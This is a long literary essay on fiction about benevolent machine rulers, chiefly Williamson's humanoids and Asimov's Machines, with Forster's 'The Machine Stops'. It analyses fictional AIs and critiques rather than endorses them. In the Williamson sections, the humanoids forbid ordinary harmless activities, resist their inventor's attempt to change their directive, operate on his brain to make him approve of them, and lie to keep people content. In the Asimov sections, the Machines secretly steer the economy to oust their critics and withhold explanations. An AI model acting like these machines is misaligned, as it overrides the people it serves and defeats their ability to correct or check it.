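# Fiction of benevolent superintelligences that run human affairs

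## The stories and the questions they raise

Since the 1940s, writers have imagined benevolent machines that are far more intelligent than people and run the world for them. Five works are among the best known. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", a novelette published in the American magazine *Astounding* in 1947, robots called humanoids exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in his linked collection *I, Robot* (1950), puts the world economy under four regional computers called the Machines. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became a film in 1970, a defence computer takes charge of the human race. Richard Brautigan's "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" (1967) is a poem of three short stanzas. Iain M. Banks's Culture stories (1987–2012), mostly novels, describe a rich interstellar society in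 which superintelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and habitats.

In much other fiction about thinking machines, the machines are the enemy. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers become conscious and overthrow the people who made them. Such stories have remained popular. A March 2026 Deseret News essay on Asimov discusses the play alongside the *Terminator* films, in which a defence network starts a nuclear war when its managers try to shut it down. Readers of these stories can easily choose a side. Asimov wanted to write a different kind of story. In *The Complete Robot*, he recalled that he sat down on June 10, 1939 to write a sentimental tale about a robot nurse, but began to imagine a robot that was "neither Menace nor Pathos", an industrial product built by matter-of-fact engineers.

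The humanoids are not cruel and the Machines calculate well, so two of the usual complaints against a ruler, malice and incompetence, do not apply. The only question left is whether they should rule at all. The computer in *Colossus* fits this description less well because it kills people to get its way, but it does deliver the peace it promises.

### Forster's Machine

An older story shows how much the ruler's competence matters. E. M. Forster published "The Machine Stops" in *The Oxford and Cambridge Review* in 1909. In the story, people live underground, each alone in a small hexagonal room where buttons supply food, music, baths, literature and the faces of friends. Each room holds a single book, the Book of the Machine, which has instructions for every contingency. Vashti, who lectures on music, kisses her copy. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, begs her to visit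 him in person. When she does, he confesses that he has climbed to the surface on his own through an old ventilation shaft.

Leaving this world becomes harder over time. At first anyone may go up with a respirator and an Egression-permit, though refined people don't bother. Kuno finds "a way of my own", and for this the Committee threatens him with Homelessness, which means expulsion into air that kills. Worm-like repair machines drag him back down, along with the ferns and brushwood from the hollow where he had been lying. Some years later the authorities abolish respirators. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer reach their subject matter, then find that they can compile an equally good lecture on the sea from earlier ones.

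The Machine keeps people comfortable, but life under it is also coercive. The authorities kill infants who promise to be strong and forbid Kuno to father a child. Vashti sometimes asks for euthanasia after a bad lecture, and the Machine refuses because deaths may not exceed births. Yet it is hard to tell who is in charge. A critic in HiLobrow's *Best 1909 Adventures (7)* (2019) asked who programs the Machine and found no clear answer. According to the narrator, nobody directs it any longer. The Central Committee announces changes that it did not cause, each technician knows only his own part of the work, and the "master brains" who understood the whole are long dead. When the music begins to groan, Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but learns that it takes no personal complaints. Then the Mending Apparatus itself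 needs repair. The beds fail, then the light and the air, and the civilisation dies.

Forster could therefore argue that the machine might break down, an argument the later writers gave up. Someone who liked life in the hexagonal rooms could reply that the machine only needed better maintenance. Williamson's and Asimov's machines do not wear out, so any objection has to be to their rule itself, and better maintenance would not answer it. It is unclear whether Forster influenced either man. Critics mostly ignored his story for much of the twentieth century, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*. When the critic Larry McCaffery asked Williamson about his early reading in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), the names that came up were H. G. Wells and the pulp fantasist A. Merritt.

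### The bomb, the planners and cybernetics

Williamson told McCaffery that he wrote "With Folded Hands" immediately after the Second World War because he felt that technologies developed "with the best intentions" might have disastrous results in the long run. In the July 1947 issue of *Astounding*, the story directly follows an editor's note on teflon, a material that withstood the fluorine and uranium hexafluoride in the pumps of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

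Asimov drew nearly the opposite moral from the same weapon. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government in his story, observes that wars of dynasty and religion never settled anything, and that people lived through them until the quarrels no longer mattered. With atomic weapons, people can't count on surviving that long. If the next war may kill everybody, there is a strong case for letting someone capable manage the causes of war, and the people in Asimov's story agree to this. Jones returned to the idea at the height of the missile age, with much less confidence.

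The period's other great quarrel was over economic planning, and whether a central office or prices and private owners should decide what a country makes and who gets it. In *The Bases of Economic Planning*, Kelley (1979) opposed planning but described its appeal fairly enough, as a vision of order in which people rank their needs by deliberation and allocate resources scientifically to meet them. The economist Friedrich Hayek attacked that vision. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society", which he reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* with a preface of June 1947, he argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is local and soon out of date, and he thought prices could pass it along where no planner could collect it. In *The Road to Serfdom* he added the political objection that people do not agree on what the economy is for, so a planner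 has to impose one set of aims on all of them. The condensed edition has sections headed "Is planning 'inevitable'?" and "Can planning free us from care?", and Asimov's and Williamson's stories can be read as answers to those questions.

A competent machine planner weakens Hayek's objection about scattered knowledge. Asimov's Machines absorb more data than any ministry could, and Byerley reports that waste and famine are over and that it hardly matters any more whether the world follows "Adam Smith or Karl Marx". Asimov does keep a trace of the knowledge problem, whether or not he got it from Hayek. Expert cotton buyers grade a bale by feeling a tuft, teasing it out and touching it with the tongue, but they cannot say what they are testing for, so nobody can feed their skill to a Machine. Hayek's other objection, about aims, applies however good the machine is, because even a planner that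 computes perfectly needs a goal.

Such targets were a central concern of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. A feedback device measures the result of its own action, compares it with a target and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. LitCharts' *I, Robot*, a study guide, describes the slow, three-wheeled robots that William Grey Walter built in 1948 and 1949, which could find a light source to recharge. Once such a machine has its target, it needs no further orders. If people are part of what it regulates, it can correct for their disobedience as it would for any other disturbance, and Asimov's plot depends on that possibility. Brautigan uses the word "cybernetic" in each of his poem's three stanzas.

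### Self-direction, paternalism and exit

A benevolent ruler uses its power over people's lives for what it believes is their good, and it can be sincere but mistaken about what that is. Such rule puts self-direction at risk, meaning people's ability to choose their own aims and act on them, individually or as a society. People can have individual self-direction without the collective kind, or the reverse. They may live as they please but have no say in where their society is going, and a society that governs itself by vote may still allow its members very little personal freedom.

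Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts is paternalist because it mainly protects the driver, while a law against drunk driving mainly protects everyone else on the road. McCaffery suggested to Williamson that the seat belt was a small-scale humanoid, a protection that ends up constricting people, and Williamson agreed at once. A seat-belt law overrides the driver's choice openly, whereas a ruler who steers people leaves their choice formally intact but arranges matters so that they choose as the ruler would like. Ending a war is harder to classify because it protects each person from the others as well as from himself, and much of what the machines in these works do is similarly mixed.

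Exit is a person's or a group's ability to leave the machines' rule and live otherwise. Forster shows why permission to leave is not enough. The bones of people the authorities expelled after a rebellion lie around the vents of his underground city, and Vashti takes them as proof that nobody can survive above ground. For exit to be possible, people must be able to live outside and be able to want that life. Hardly anyone in the story wants it by the time the respirators disappear.

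### Reasons that people cannot follow and reasons that nobody tells them

Reasoning is beyond human grasp if people could not follow it even if someone explained it. A dog at the vet is in a similar position, because its owner hides nothing but cannot make it understand why the injection is good for it. Reasoning is withheld if people might be able to follow it but the ruler does not share it, as when a doctor keeps a diagnosis from a patient to avoid frightening her.

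Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, describes a related division by Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three kinds of opacity in algorithmic decision-making: deliberate concealment, opacity due to a lack of technical training, and opacity intrinsic to the system. Study can remedy a lack of training, so the second kind does not put anything beyond human understanding, but it does leave most people dependent on the few who have studied.

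Disclosure helps if a ruler is withholding an explanation, but not if people couldn't understand one. A ruler that would rather not explain itself has a motive to claim that people wouldn't understand, and people can't easily check whether that is true. Asimov's Machines involve both problems. Each was developed in ten steps, with one artificial brain helping to calculate a more complicated one at each step, and no human can check the result. But when Byerley asks a Machine about a forecast that went wrong, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist he consults, takes this as a refusal to explain rather than a lack of an explanation.

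Forster's characters no longer understand the Machine as a whole because they have let that knowledge lapse. Human minds devised it, so it cannot be beyond human understanding, and nobody is hiding the design.

### What to ask of each work

One question is who chooses the machine's aims. It could be the people now living, the designers who wrote the machine's first instruction, or the machine itself, which has to interpret that instruction in cases the designers never considered. Asimov's robots start from the First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. According to Calvin, the Machines apply this law to humanity as a whole, a change that no human being voted for. In Forster's story, the aims come from an "invincible pressure" to which the Committee yields, and no one chooses them.

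One question is whether people know that they are ruled. Vashti's contemporaries pray to the Machine while maintaining that it is their tool. People can misunderstand their relationship to a ruler they can see, and a ruler can also stay hidden altogether.

Can the people being ruled check, refuse or leave? Checking means comparing the ruler's claims with evidence the ruler does not control. Vashti cannot do even a little of this, because the Committee declines to tell her whether others have complained about the music. Refusing means staying without complying, and it matters only if it changes what happens. If the ruler expected an executive to ignore an order and adjusted the order to allow for it, his refusal changes nothing. Leaving is subject to the conditions that the bones in Forster's story suggest. A work may grant one of these powers and deny the others, so it helps to ask about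 them separately.

### Whose verdict?

People quote these works as though each expressed a single opinion, but the opinion they quote is often a character's. It may differ from the view that the plot, ending and narration support, and both are distinct from what the author said elsewhere.

On Vashti's air-ship, three people in turn exclaim how far humanity has advanced, thanks to the Machine, and the attendant then pulls down a metal blind to block the view of the Himalayas. Forster's narrator sometimes seems to join in the praise ("Doubtless the Committee was right"), leaving the reader to notice the irony. The ending makes it clear when the narrator mourns a humanity "strangled in the garments that he had woven". Even so, the story does not necessarily endorse everything Kuno says. Nothing in the plot supports his last claim, that nobody will ever start the Machine again because humanity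 has learnt its lesson, and an air-ship smashes through the city as he speaks.

Asimov's story is harder to interpret. Byerley responds to what the Machines have done with "How horrible!" and Calvin with "Perhaps how wonderful!" Deseret News treats the ending as an open question for the reader, though its summary omits Calvin's "perhaps". Calvin gets the last long speech, which gives her view some weight, but she admits she is guessing, and the plot never confirms her guess. Brautigan's poem has no plot, so readers have only the speaker and tone to go on. Banks wrote his series over twenty-five years and with many narrators, so the verdict may differ from book to book.

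Authors' remarks about their stories are also evidence, and it matters when they made them. Williamson's notes for "With Folded Hands" show that when he wrote it, he intended its theme to be a perfect machine that would prove perfectly destructive. Some forty years later he traced the story's emotional force to an over-protected childhood and a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection", and said he had made the connection only on looking back. The later remark is evidence about Williamson, but it doesn't settle what the story endorses. For the sequel, *The Humanoids*, he planned a tragic ending in which brainwashed people believe they are happy. His editor, John W. Campbell, had steered him towards psychic powers as a way of resolving the plot, and the published ending was ambiguous. Williamson saw reviews from perhaps fifty newspapers, and he told McCaffery that no two reviewers had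 read it the same way.

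## Williamson's humanoids: protection that forbids almost everything

Underhill, the main character of "With Folded Hands", sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. His business is failing before any humanoid arrives. The town already has more robots than it can use, his own breaks the crockery, and he doesn't know how he will pay for his next consignment. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a showroom that wasn't there the week before. The machines inside are small, black and graceful, and run the place without human staff. One of them greets him by name and tells him it is time to discuss the liquidation of his business.

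The early scenes, which Barnes & Noble's *The Humanoids* page reprints from a 1996 edition, are close to a comedy about salesmanship. The humanoids hand out a glossy booklet in which a woman works at a stove, a typewriter and a factory machine, then lounges or dances while a humanoid does the work for her. They offer a free trial with no payment down. The next morning, one of them gives Underhill a document that would assign his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for service. When he says he doesn't intend to give up his business, the humanoid answers, "You have no choice, really."

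The town soon gives in to the humanoids. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. A customer wants her money back for the android she bought last week. The bank, which now holds a very large deposit from the Institute, refuses Underhill another loan, and humanoids soon stand at its windows. They also assist the judges and lawyers who handle his bankruptcy. He never signs the assignment, but they demolish his premises anyway.

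His wife Aurora has meanwhile accepted the free trial and is delighted with it. The humanoid cooks, does her hair and gives their daughter Gay a music lesson. More of them arrive and add a second storey to the house while Underhill is asleep. The new doors have no knobs, and only a humanoid can open them. The family can't work the bath taps or open a window, because someone might drown himself or jump. Aurora loses her kitchen knives, her sewing needles and the car. She turns to novels, and the humanoids take those too, because the characters are unhappy and in danger. Their son Frank loses his football, skates and pocketknife. When Underhill suggests bitterly that the boy might have wooden blocks, a humanoid explains that wood has splinters and offers plastic ones.

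Gay, who is eleven and wants to be a great musician, suffers a different kind of loss. The humanoids let her keep her violin, and she improves after they replace her teachers. Then she tells her father that she is giving up the violin because she will never play as well as they do, however hard she works, and she sees no use in going on.

### Sledge's confession and Underhill's happiness

Aurora has taken in a lodger, a sick old man called Sledge who claims to be a scientist from a distant planet, Wing IV. Underhill privately awards a point for every impossible thing Aurora's lodgers say, and Sledge earns many by claiming to have travelled a hundred and nine light-years and discovered a universal force called rhodomagnetism. Then the humanoid in Underhill's office mentions that it is rhodomagnetic, and Underhill realises that Sledge has been telling the truth.

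Sledge invented the humanoids. As a young man he published a few pages of mathematics about the forces inside the atom and saw no use for them. Others used them to make weapons, and a war of less than a year destroyed most life on Wing IV. Sick with guilt, he set out to build robots that no general could turn into weapons. A single brain on Wing IV, the Central, would run them all, and he designed it so that nobody could change its basic command, which the humanoids call the Prime Directive. He was pleased with the result until a man crossed burning mountains on foot to shoot him. The humanoids operated on the man's brain, and afterwards he lay in bed smiling and whispering that he liked them. Sledge went to see how people lived under the humanoids and found them comfortable and idle, with laboratories forbidden, alcohol rationed, sex supervised and suicide out of reach. When he tried to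 change the directive, the humanoids overpowered him and put him on a ship.

Sledge has one protection left, an order he built into the humanoids not to enter the place where he lives, touch him or interfere with him unless he asks. In his shabby rooms above the garage, he is building a weapon meant to set off a nuclear reaction in the seas of Wing IV and destroy the Central. Underhill steals back his own tools from the basement and makes the missing parts. When the device is ready, Sledge aims it and Underhill watches the humanoids on the roof across the alley, waiting for them to stop, but they go on building.

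In the story, reprinted in Moskowitz's anthology of magazine stories *Doorway Into Time* (1966), a humanoid breaks the lock, disconnects the weapon and cheerfully explains that the Central has had a shield ever since the humanoids examined the one the would-be assassin was wearing. They knew about Sledge's project all along. He had counted on their lack of creativity, but they let him finish because they wanted the new reaction he was creating as a source of power.

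Sledge collapses, gives up his immunity and goes to hospital. The next day he is pink and hearty, with a bandage around the back of his head. A humanoid says surgeons have removed a benign tumour that had made him imagine he was an engineer and dislike the directive. Sledge remarks that whoever designed the humanoids, they're "pretty wonderful". In the car home Underhill shakes with terror. When the driver asks what is wrong, he says he has just found out that he is perfectly happy and that they won't have to operate on him. Using his private game as an alibi, he adds that he always knew Sledge was lying.

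Underhill folds his hands on his knees, as Sledge's were folded on the hospital sheet. In a note on the story, Galaxy Press reads the gesture as obedience and submission. It is also the posture of someone with nothing to do. Williamson often mentions hands earlier in the story, describing Sledge's huge, scarred ones and Underhill's pleasure in using his own to mend a screen door.

### How guarding defeats obeying

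The directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", lists three duties without ranking them. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* finds the same basic rules in Asimov's laws of robotics, but Asimov's wording ranks them, since a robot must obey unless the order conflicts with the First Law. Williamson reveals the ranking only through the humanoids' behavior. When one of them walks in on the weapon, Sledge forbids it to stay, and it replies that his freedom is subordinate to the Prime Directive.

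A duty to guard people need not forbid almost everything, since a lifeguard guards swimmers and still lets them swim. The trouble begins with what the humanoids count as harm, as the case of Aurora's sweets shows. She wants a bite of candy. But sweets can make a person overweight, and the slightest excess weight shortens life, which is a harm the humanoids must guard her from. When guarding conflicts with obeying, guarding wins, so she gets no candy. Only this last step is easy to dispute. Yet by the same argument the humanoids can obey only orders that carry no risk at all, which rules out a football, a needle, a drive in the car and almost anything else people want to do.

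Nobody asks how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or how much Aurora enjoys candy. The humanoids never weigh a small danger to someone against a large pleasure for that same person, though they do compare injuries to different people. One of them tells Underhill that they cannot injure anyone except to prevent a greater injury to someone else.

The humanoids say they exist to increase people's happiness as well as their safety, which should limit what they forbid. Aurora is in tears, and if her misery counts, refusing her does harm. Enough harm of this kind should make them relent. But they confiscate novels for being about unhappy people and boast of having ended unhappiness on other planets, so the blog Adventures Fantastic can't be quite right that they consider only physical harm and overlook the psychological harm of too much protection. They notice misery and regard it as a fault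 in the person who has it, which a surgeon can remove while the prohibition stays in place. Once they can make anyone content with anything, their concern for happiness no longer limits what they may forbid.

The humanoids treat protest the same way. When Underhill tells one that it is choking the life out of mankind, it answers that he can't tell good from evil, and that he proved this by trying to break the directive. On that reasoning, no objection to the directive could be valid, because making one shows that the speaker is unfit to judge.

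The command to serve also causes harm, independently of the command to guard. When Underhill asks for doorknobs so that he can get into the bathroom by himself, the humanoid replies, without mentioning danger, that people have no need to open doors because its service "includes every task". The order is harmless and easy to carry out, but the humanoid refuses it because it takes serving people to mean doing everything for them.

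A better directive, one that tolerated ordinary risks and gave weight to people's wishes, would let Frank have his football. Sledge came to think so himself and wanted to leave people free to risk their lives and take the consequences. But his second decision had been to put the directive beyond anyone's reach. He had a decent reason, since politicians and adventurers had wanted his robots for looting other planets, but keeping them out also meant that he could not correct his own mistake.

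Even a better directive would not have given Gay her music back, because the humanoids would outplay her under any rule. Her case may be less general than she thinks, since every child with a good teacher plays worse than the teacher, and many keep playing. But Gay had wanted to be great, and a pupil can hope to catch up with a human teacher one day, though not with a humanoid.

The humanoids are, for the most part, surprisingly open about all this. Humans can follow their reasoning, and even a ten-year-old could understand the point about splinters. They answer whatever anyone asks, including questions about how completely they mean to supervise people. The explanations don't help Aurora, because nothing she says in reply can change the outcome. Underhill catches them in a lie only at the end, over the story of the tumour, and concludes that they have learned to lie to keep people contented.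 Asimov's "Liar!", which Moskowitz reprints in the same anthology, has a robot that lies to spare people's feelings, though it doesn't operate on anyone's brain.

### What Sledge's contentment proves

Underhill believes that Sledge is happy after the operation, and nothing in the narration suggests otherwise. The operation has some merit, and a doctor who could relieve torment like Sledge's might be tempted to perform it. Sledge was dying on the floor after decades of guilt over a ruined planet, and now he is well and no longer feels guilty.

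But his approval of the humanoids can't count in their favour. Approval is evidence that a ruler is good only if people would have withheld it from a bad one, and the operation produces approval whatever the ruler is like. The same goes for the humanoids' claim that others have protested, "but only at first", since they could say this even if everyone who protested had been right to.

Sledge's earlier wishes are better evidence. He had spent nearly fifty years running from the humanoids. The surgeons removed the memories and knowledge on which his opinion rested, so he lost that opinion without reconsidering it.

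Underhill's claim to be happy is even weaker, since he makes it to avoid surgery. He and Sledge say nearly the same thing, so a visitor to Two Rivers who asked people whether they were content would learn very little.

### Did the people consent?

The townspeople arguably did consent. The humanoids don't take Two Rivers by force. The salesman who quits is glad to stop working, Aurora invites the humanoid in, and Underhill's customers leave him for a better product. A free trial normally improves consent because people can see what they are getting. Most of the town would quite likely have voted for the humanoids in the first week.

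This part of the story fits a little awkwardly with its reputation as a defence of liberty. The Libertarian Futurist Society gave the story a Prometheus Hall of Fame award in 2018, and Stoddard wrote the society's appreciation, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*. But the humanoids first defeat Underhill by competing with him, offering better goods and sounder credit. The courts come in later, to deal with a bankruptcy that his debts had made likely anyway, so a reader who objects to coercion has to identify when it starts.

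During the trial, Underhill finds a humanoid in his kitchen and orders it out. It says that it can't leave unless Aurora requests it, which implies that she could end the arrangement. He tries to persuade her, she begins to cry, and he gives in. Some time later she asks whether they can ever be rid of the machines, and the humanoid beside them answers that its function is to serve all men forever. Underhill has signed nothing in between, so either Aurora's power to send the humanoid away was never real or it lapsed without notice. She had sampled the humanoids' cooking and hairdressing, but nobody had shown her that the service includes surgery to remove a customer's dislike of it.

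The humanoid calls the signature a legal formality and means it. The only advantage of signing that Underhill hears about is priority when units are available. He treats his refusal as a matter of honour, but it only gains him time. The humanoids take over his house without his signature, and at the end one of them tells him that he must now accept their total service without further delay.

Sledge does formally consent to total service, as the rules require, but only when he is dying without it. After disabling the weapon, the humanoid stands still while he gasps for breath on the floor. It explains that the danger to the directive is over, so his immunity, which it overrode minutes earlier, applies again and it can neither help nor hinder him. Sledge whispers that he gives up his immunity. The humanoid asks whether he wishes to accept total service, and he nods and says "I do".

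No one can escape the humanoids. When Frank runs away, one recognises him on the road and returns him to school. Sledge has moved from planet to planet, publishing his discoveries in the hope that someone would become strong enough to resist, but each time the humanoids have arrived before anyone could. If a person still wants to leave, the surgeons can remove the desire.

People in Two Rivers thought they were agreeing to a household appliance, but it turned out to be a permanent guardian. It is harder to say whether anyone would knowingly agree to such a guardian. People in Two Rivers had little reason to, since not much was wrong there apart from Underhill's money troubles, but the survivors of the war on Wing IV might well have agreed.

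### The bomb and a boyhood in New Mexico

Sledge's history is obviously modeled on the atomic bomb. A theorist with a military research grant works out some harmless-looking mathematics about the atom, and within two years a planet is in ruins. Williamson told McCaffery that he wrote the story just after the war, and Moskowitz mentions that Williamson had served in the Pacific air war. His editor, John W. Campbell, was looking for fiction of this kind. In a 1946 preface that Moskowitz quotes, Campbell argued that a modern writer not only predicts atomic weapons but also takes an interest in what they will do to society. Williamson went further and asked what a frightened and guilty man might build afterwards to make sure that it never happened again. Above the story's opening page, Astounding Science Fiction (1947) printed a line saying that to serve and obey mankind was good but to protect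 was to destroy.

Decades later Williamson traced the story's feeling to an over-protected childhood. This is a little puzzling, because he also told McCaffery that he rode to school on horseback, worked alone with cattle, and lived several miles from his neighbours. He described growing up with very little human contact, so perhaps by over-protected he meant that he saw too little of other people, but that is a guess.

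Williamson wasn't hostile to technology, at least later on. He told McCaffery that any utopia without it was wrongheaded, and that forest fires had hurt more people than accidents in nuclear laboratories. In *Classic Jack Williamson Interview*, Truesdale (1976) records his regret that science fiction had lost faith in technology and the future. Although he made these remarks about thirty years or more after the story, they suit it. Sledge doesn't blame machines in general, but says he had put too much faith in facts and too little in people, and had wanted to reduce all experience to formula. McCaffery finds a deep ambivalence about reason throughout Williamson's fiction, and Sledge's confession is a clear example.

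### *The Humanoids* and its disputed ending

Williamson wrote a sequel about the humanoids almost at once. *Astounding* serialised it in 1948 as "...And Searching Mind", and it became a book the following year. Campbell reportedly steered Williamson towards writing about psychic powers in it, which fits Moskowitz's account of Campbell as an editor. According to Moskowitz, Campbell constantly fed his writers plot ideas, demanded and got elaborate rewrites, and was particularly interested in stories about telepathy, teleportation and other strange human powers.

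The book is nearly as much a retelling as a sequel. It has a different planet and cast, and Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* gives the inventor's name as Warren Mansfield. The main character, the scientist Clay Forester, runs a secret weapons project while his world drifts towards war. In Williamson's *Humanoids* (1949), the machines appear in government instead of opening a shop. Forester sees one beside the old president throw off its human disguise, revealing a beautiful machine. Consent is therefore weaker than in Two Rivers, since a humanoid was already among the people in charge before anyone knew what it was. However, the case for accepting the humanoids is stronger, because they prevent a war that Forester's weapons would have helped to fight.

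The humanoids also have a gentler tool than surgery, a drug called euphoride that they give to people who remain unhappy under their care. It takes away distress and much of the memory that goes with it. Forester's wife Ruth receives it and becomes placid and childlike. A reader may find this more disturbing than the operation on Sledge, who had tried to blow up a planet, because Ruth was only unhappy.

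Frank Ironsmith, an easygoing young mathematician who works under Forester, defends the humanoids, and they let him come and go unattended. He thinks people have gained powers they are not yet fit to handle and need guardians until their understanding of themselves catches up. Forester thinks Ironsmith is a traitor. Forester joins a small band of rebels with psychic gifts, led by Mark White, who try to reach the Central on Wing IV and alter the directive, but they fail. After treatment, Forester wakes to find his hatred gone and agrees that the humanoids were right.

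On the hopeful reading, he can be believed. He had been a harried and suspicious man who built terrible weapons, and his hatred of the humanoids came partly from jealousy of Ironsmith. Losing that hatred may be a recovery. Humans also end the novel with mental powers that nobody in Two Rivers had, so they still have something to do. Kirkus Reviews calls the novelette's ending chilling and the novel "more hopeful".

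On the horrifying reading, Forester ends up like Sledge. The humanoids have altered his mind, and he now approves of them. The reader has followed the story through that mind, so no unaltered observer remains at the end to object. This is close to the ending Williamson first planned, in which brainwashed people believe they are happy.

Forester's approval doesn't show whether the hopeful or the horrifying reading is right, because he would say the same things whether the humanoids had cured him or broken him. The same was true of Sledge. Ironsmith provides real evidence for the hopeful reading, since the humanoids have not treated him and he took their side while he was free to oppose them. The novelette has no comparable evidence. But Ironsmith is free because the humanoids trust him, so he is praising a system of supervision from which he is exempt. Ruth, who lives under it, is in no state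 to give an opinion. The horrifying reading seems stronger overall, though the plot rewards Ironsmith and never proves him wrong, which would be odd in a plain horror story.

Williamson returned to the problem more than thirty years later in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980). It is about colonists whose ancestors fled the humanoids and who have good reason to fear that the humanoids will follow. McCaffery describes the book as a re-examination of the dilemma of people and machines.

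## Asimov's Machines: an economy steered without telling anyone

The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" direct the economy of the whole Earth. Unlike the humanoids, who will explain themselves to anyone who asks, one of the Machines refuses to account for a mistake when the head of the world government asks it to.

Asimov tells the story almost entirely through conversation. In 2052 Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, invites Susan Calvin to his study in New York and raises a problem so small that he hardly knows how to describe it. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule. The mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have produced too little since the spring, and the hydroponics plant at Tientsin in China is laying men off. The surplus steel amounts to a few days of world demand at most, and if Tientsin has too many engineers, Java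 and Ceylon can use them.

Byerley worries because the errors ought to be impossible. There are four Machines, one for each Region of the Earth, and for about ten years they have worked out what the world should produce and where. The Machines cannot enforce their directions. People follow them because they know it is the wisest course, and as a result there is no unemployment, no shortages and no wars over property. Byerley expects those wars to come back if people lose faith in the Machines.

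Byerley has already tried the obvious checks. Vincent Silver, research director at the company that built the Machines, told him that they correct their own faults and that no human could inspect them anyway, since each is the product of ten rounds of brains designing brains. Byerley then secretly gave a Machine the original steel data, its own answer and the actual outcome, and asked about the discrepancy. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver said that the Machine might have lacked the data for a definite answer, though he admitted that this was unlikely. He also suggested that the First Law might keep a Machine from answering when the answer would imply that it could harm someone.

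### Four officials and a society of malcontents

Byerley decides that the cause must be human and visits the four officials who run the Regions. Ching Hso-lin in Shanghai, whose Region holds half the world's people, calls his own job largely a sinecure because the Machine does all the work. Lincoln Ngoma, in the booming Tropic Region, considers his Machine a labour-saving device that his people could manage without. Madame Szegeczowska in Geneva is content for hers to make old, tired Europe an economic appendage of the North, living in peace as Greece once did under Rome. Hiram Mackenzie in Ottawa regards the Machine as a tool that is useless without people intelligent enough to ask it the right questions.

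None of them is worried. Ching says that the East wastes less than a tenth of one percent of its output. Byerley reminds him that in the Machine's first years the figure was nearer a thousandth of one percent. Ching replies that the yeast industry, which feeds most of his 1.7 billion people, is twenty times its old size, and that imperfections grow with complications. The industry's size alone can't explain why waste has risen by up to a hundredfold as a share of output, but its complexity might. It grows over two thousand strains of yeast with different diets, adds new ones every month, and has to keep up with fashions in flavour.

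Ching also mentions Rama Vrasayana, who ran a plant that extracted iodine from brine. The Machine allowed a competitor with a better process to open in the same city, and Vrasayana went out of business. Ching was surprised that the Machine never warned Vrasayana to renovate or merge, because preventing that kind of duplication is one of its chief tasks. Vrasayana now works as an engineer at the new plant, with less responsibility and pay.

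The canal is late because of a cave-in. Ngoma says that the engineer in charge, Francisco Villafranca, based the work on figures that left out the effect of heavy rain on the sides of the cut. Villafranca insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that it had given a different answer the first time. His superiors offered him a lower post and he quit. At Almaden, Szegeczowska suspects that the Northern company in charge of the mines never consulted the Machine. The company is now selling the mines to a group of Spaniards.

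Byerley finds that Vrasayana and Villafranca both belonged to the Society for Humanity, as do five directors of World Steel and at least one man at the mining company. The Society grew out of the movement that kept robots from taking jobs on Earth. It is small, but its members are powerful heads of factories and farming combines who resent being "the Machine's office-boy" and believe that the Machines are destroying human initiative. Mackenzie thinks they would have opposed mathematics or writing when those were new. Byerley concludes that they are deliberately ignoring the Machines' directions to ruin public faith in the Machines. He wants to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post and make future applicants swear that they don't belong to it.

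### Calvin's argument

Calvin tells Byerley that the ban won't work because he has misunderstood what is happening. She reaches her explanation by ruling out the others, and he has already supplied two of the steps. If Silver is right, the circuits are not at fault.

The data are not at fault either. Mackenzie explains that a Machine checks each figure against everything else it knows. If someone told it that the average July temperature in Iowa was 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would refuse to plan the harvest from that figure. To fool it, a saboteur would need a large set of figures that were all slightly wrong but consistent with one another, which Mackenzie thinks no human could produce.

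Byerley's remaining theory is that the answers are correct and people ignore them. Calvin replies that when an executive departs from his instructions, that becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine learns how far he strays and in which direction, and adjusts its next instruction to compensate. She gives no figures, but suppose the Machine needs 100 units of steel from a mill whose director always delivers 90 percent of what it orders. It orders 111, and the director, believing he is defying it, delivers almost exactly 100.

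This works only if the director's habit is steady. If he delivers anything between 80 and 100 percent, an order for 111 could produce anywhere from 89 to 111 units. If he ignores the order and always makes 90 units, raising it doesn't help. The Machine calculates that he delivered 81 percent of 111 and raises its order to 123, but he still makes 90. However, the Machine also directs the other mills and can order the missing ten from one of them. Calvin's claim is therefore more believable for an economy than for a single mill. A large group acting together and unpredictably might still defeat the Machines, and Byerley fears that the Society is such a group.

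If Calvin is right, the Machines must have intended the errors. She thinks they are causing very slight disruptions, just enough to dislodge the few people who threaten them. Vrasayana has lost his factory, Villafranca no longer runs an important project, the mining company is giving up Almaden, and the directors of World Steel are losing control of the industry or soon will.

The claim that the Machines compensate for disobedience only rebuts Byerley's theory. If they can allow for disobedience, any error that remains must be one they chose to leave uncorrected. Compensation plays no direct part in these men's downfall, because correcting for their disobedience would hide the failures that Calvin's explanation depends on.

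### A law for humanity

Calvin still has to explain why robots would do this, since the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being and Vrasayana has clearly suffered an injury. She answers that the Machines work for all humanity rather than for any single person, so under their version of the law no Machine may harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. In her account, nobody reprogrammed the Machines to follow this version, and they are applying the original law to humanity as a whole.

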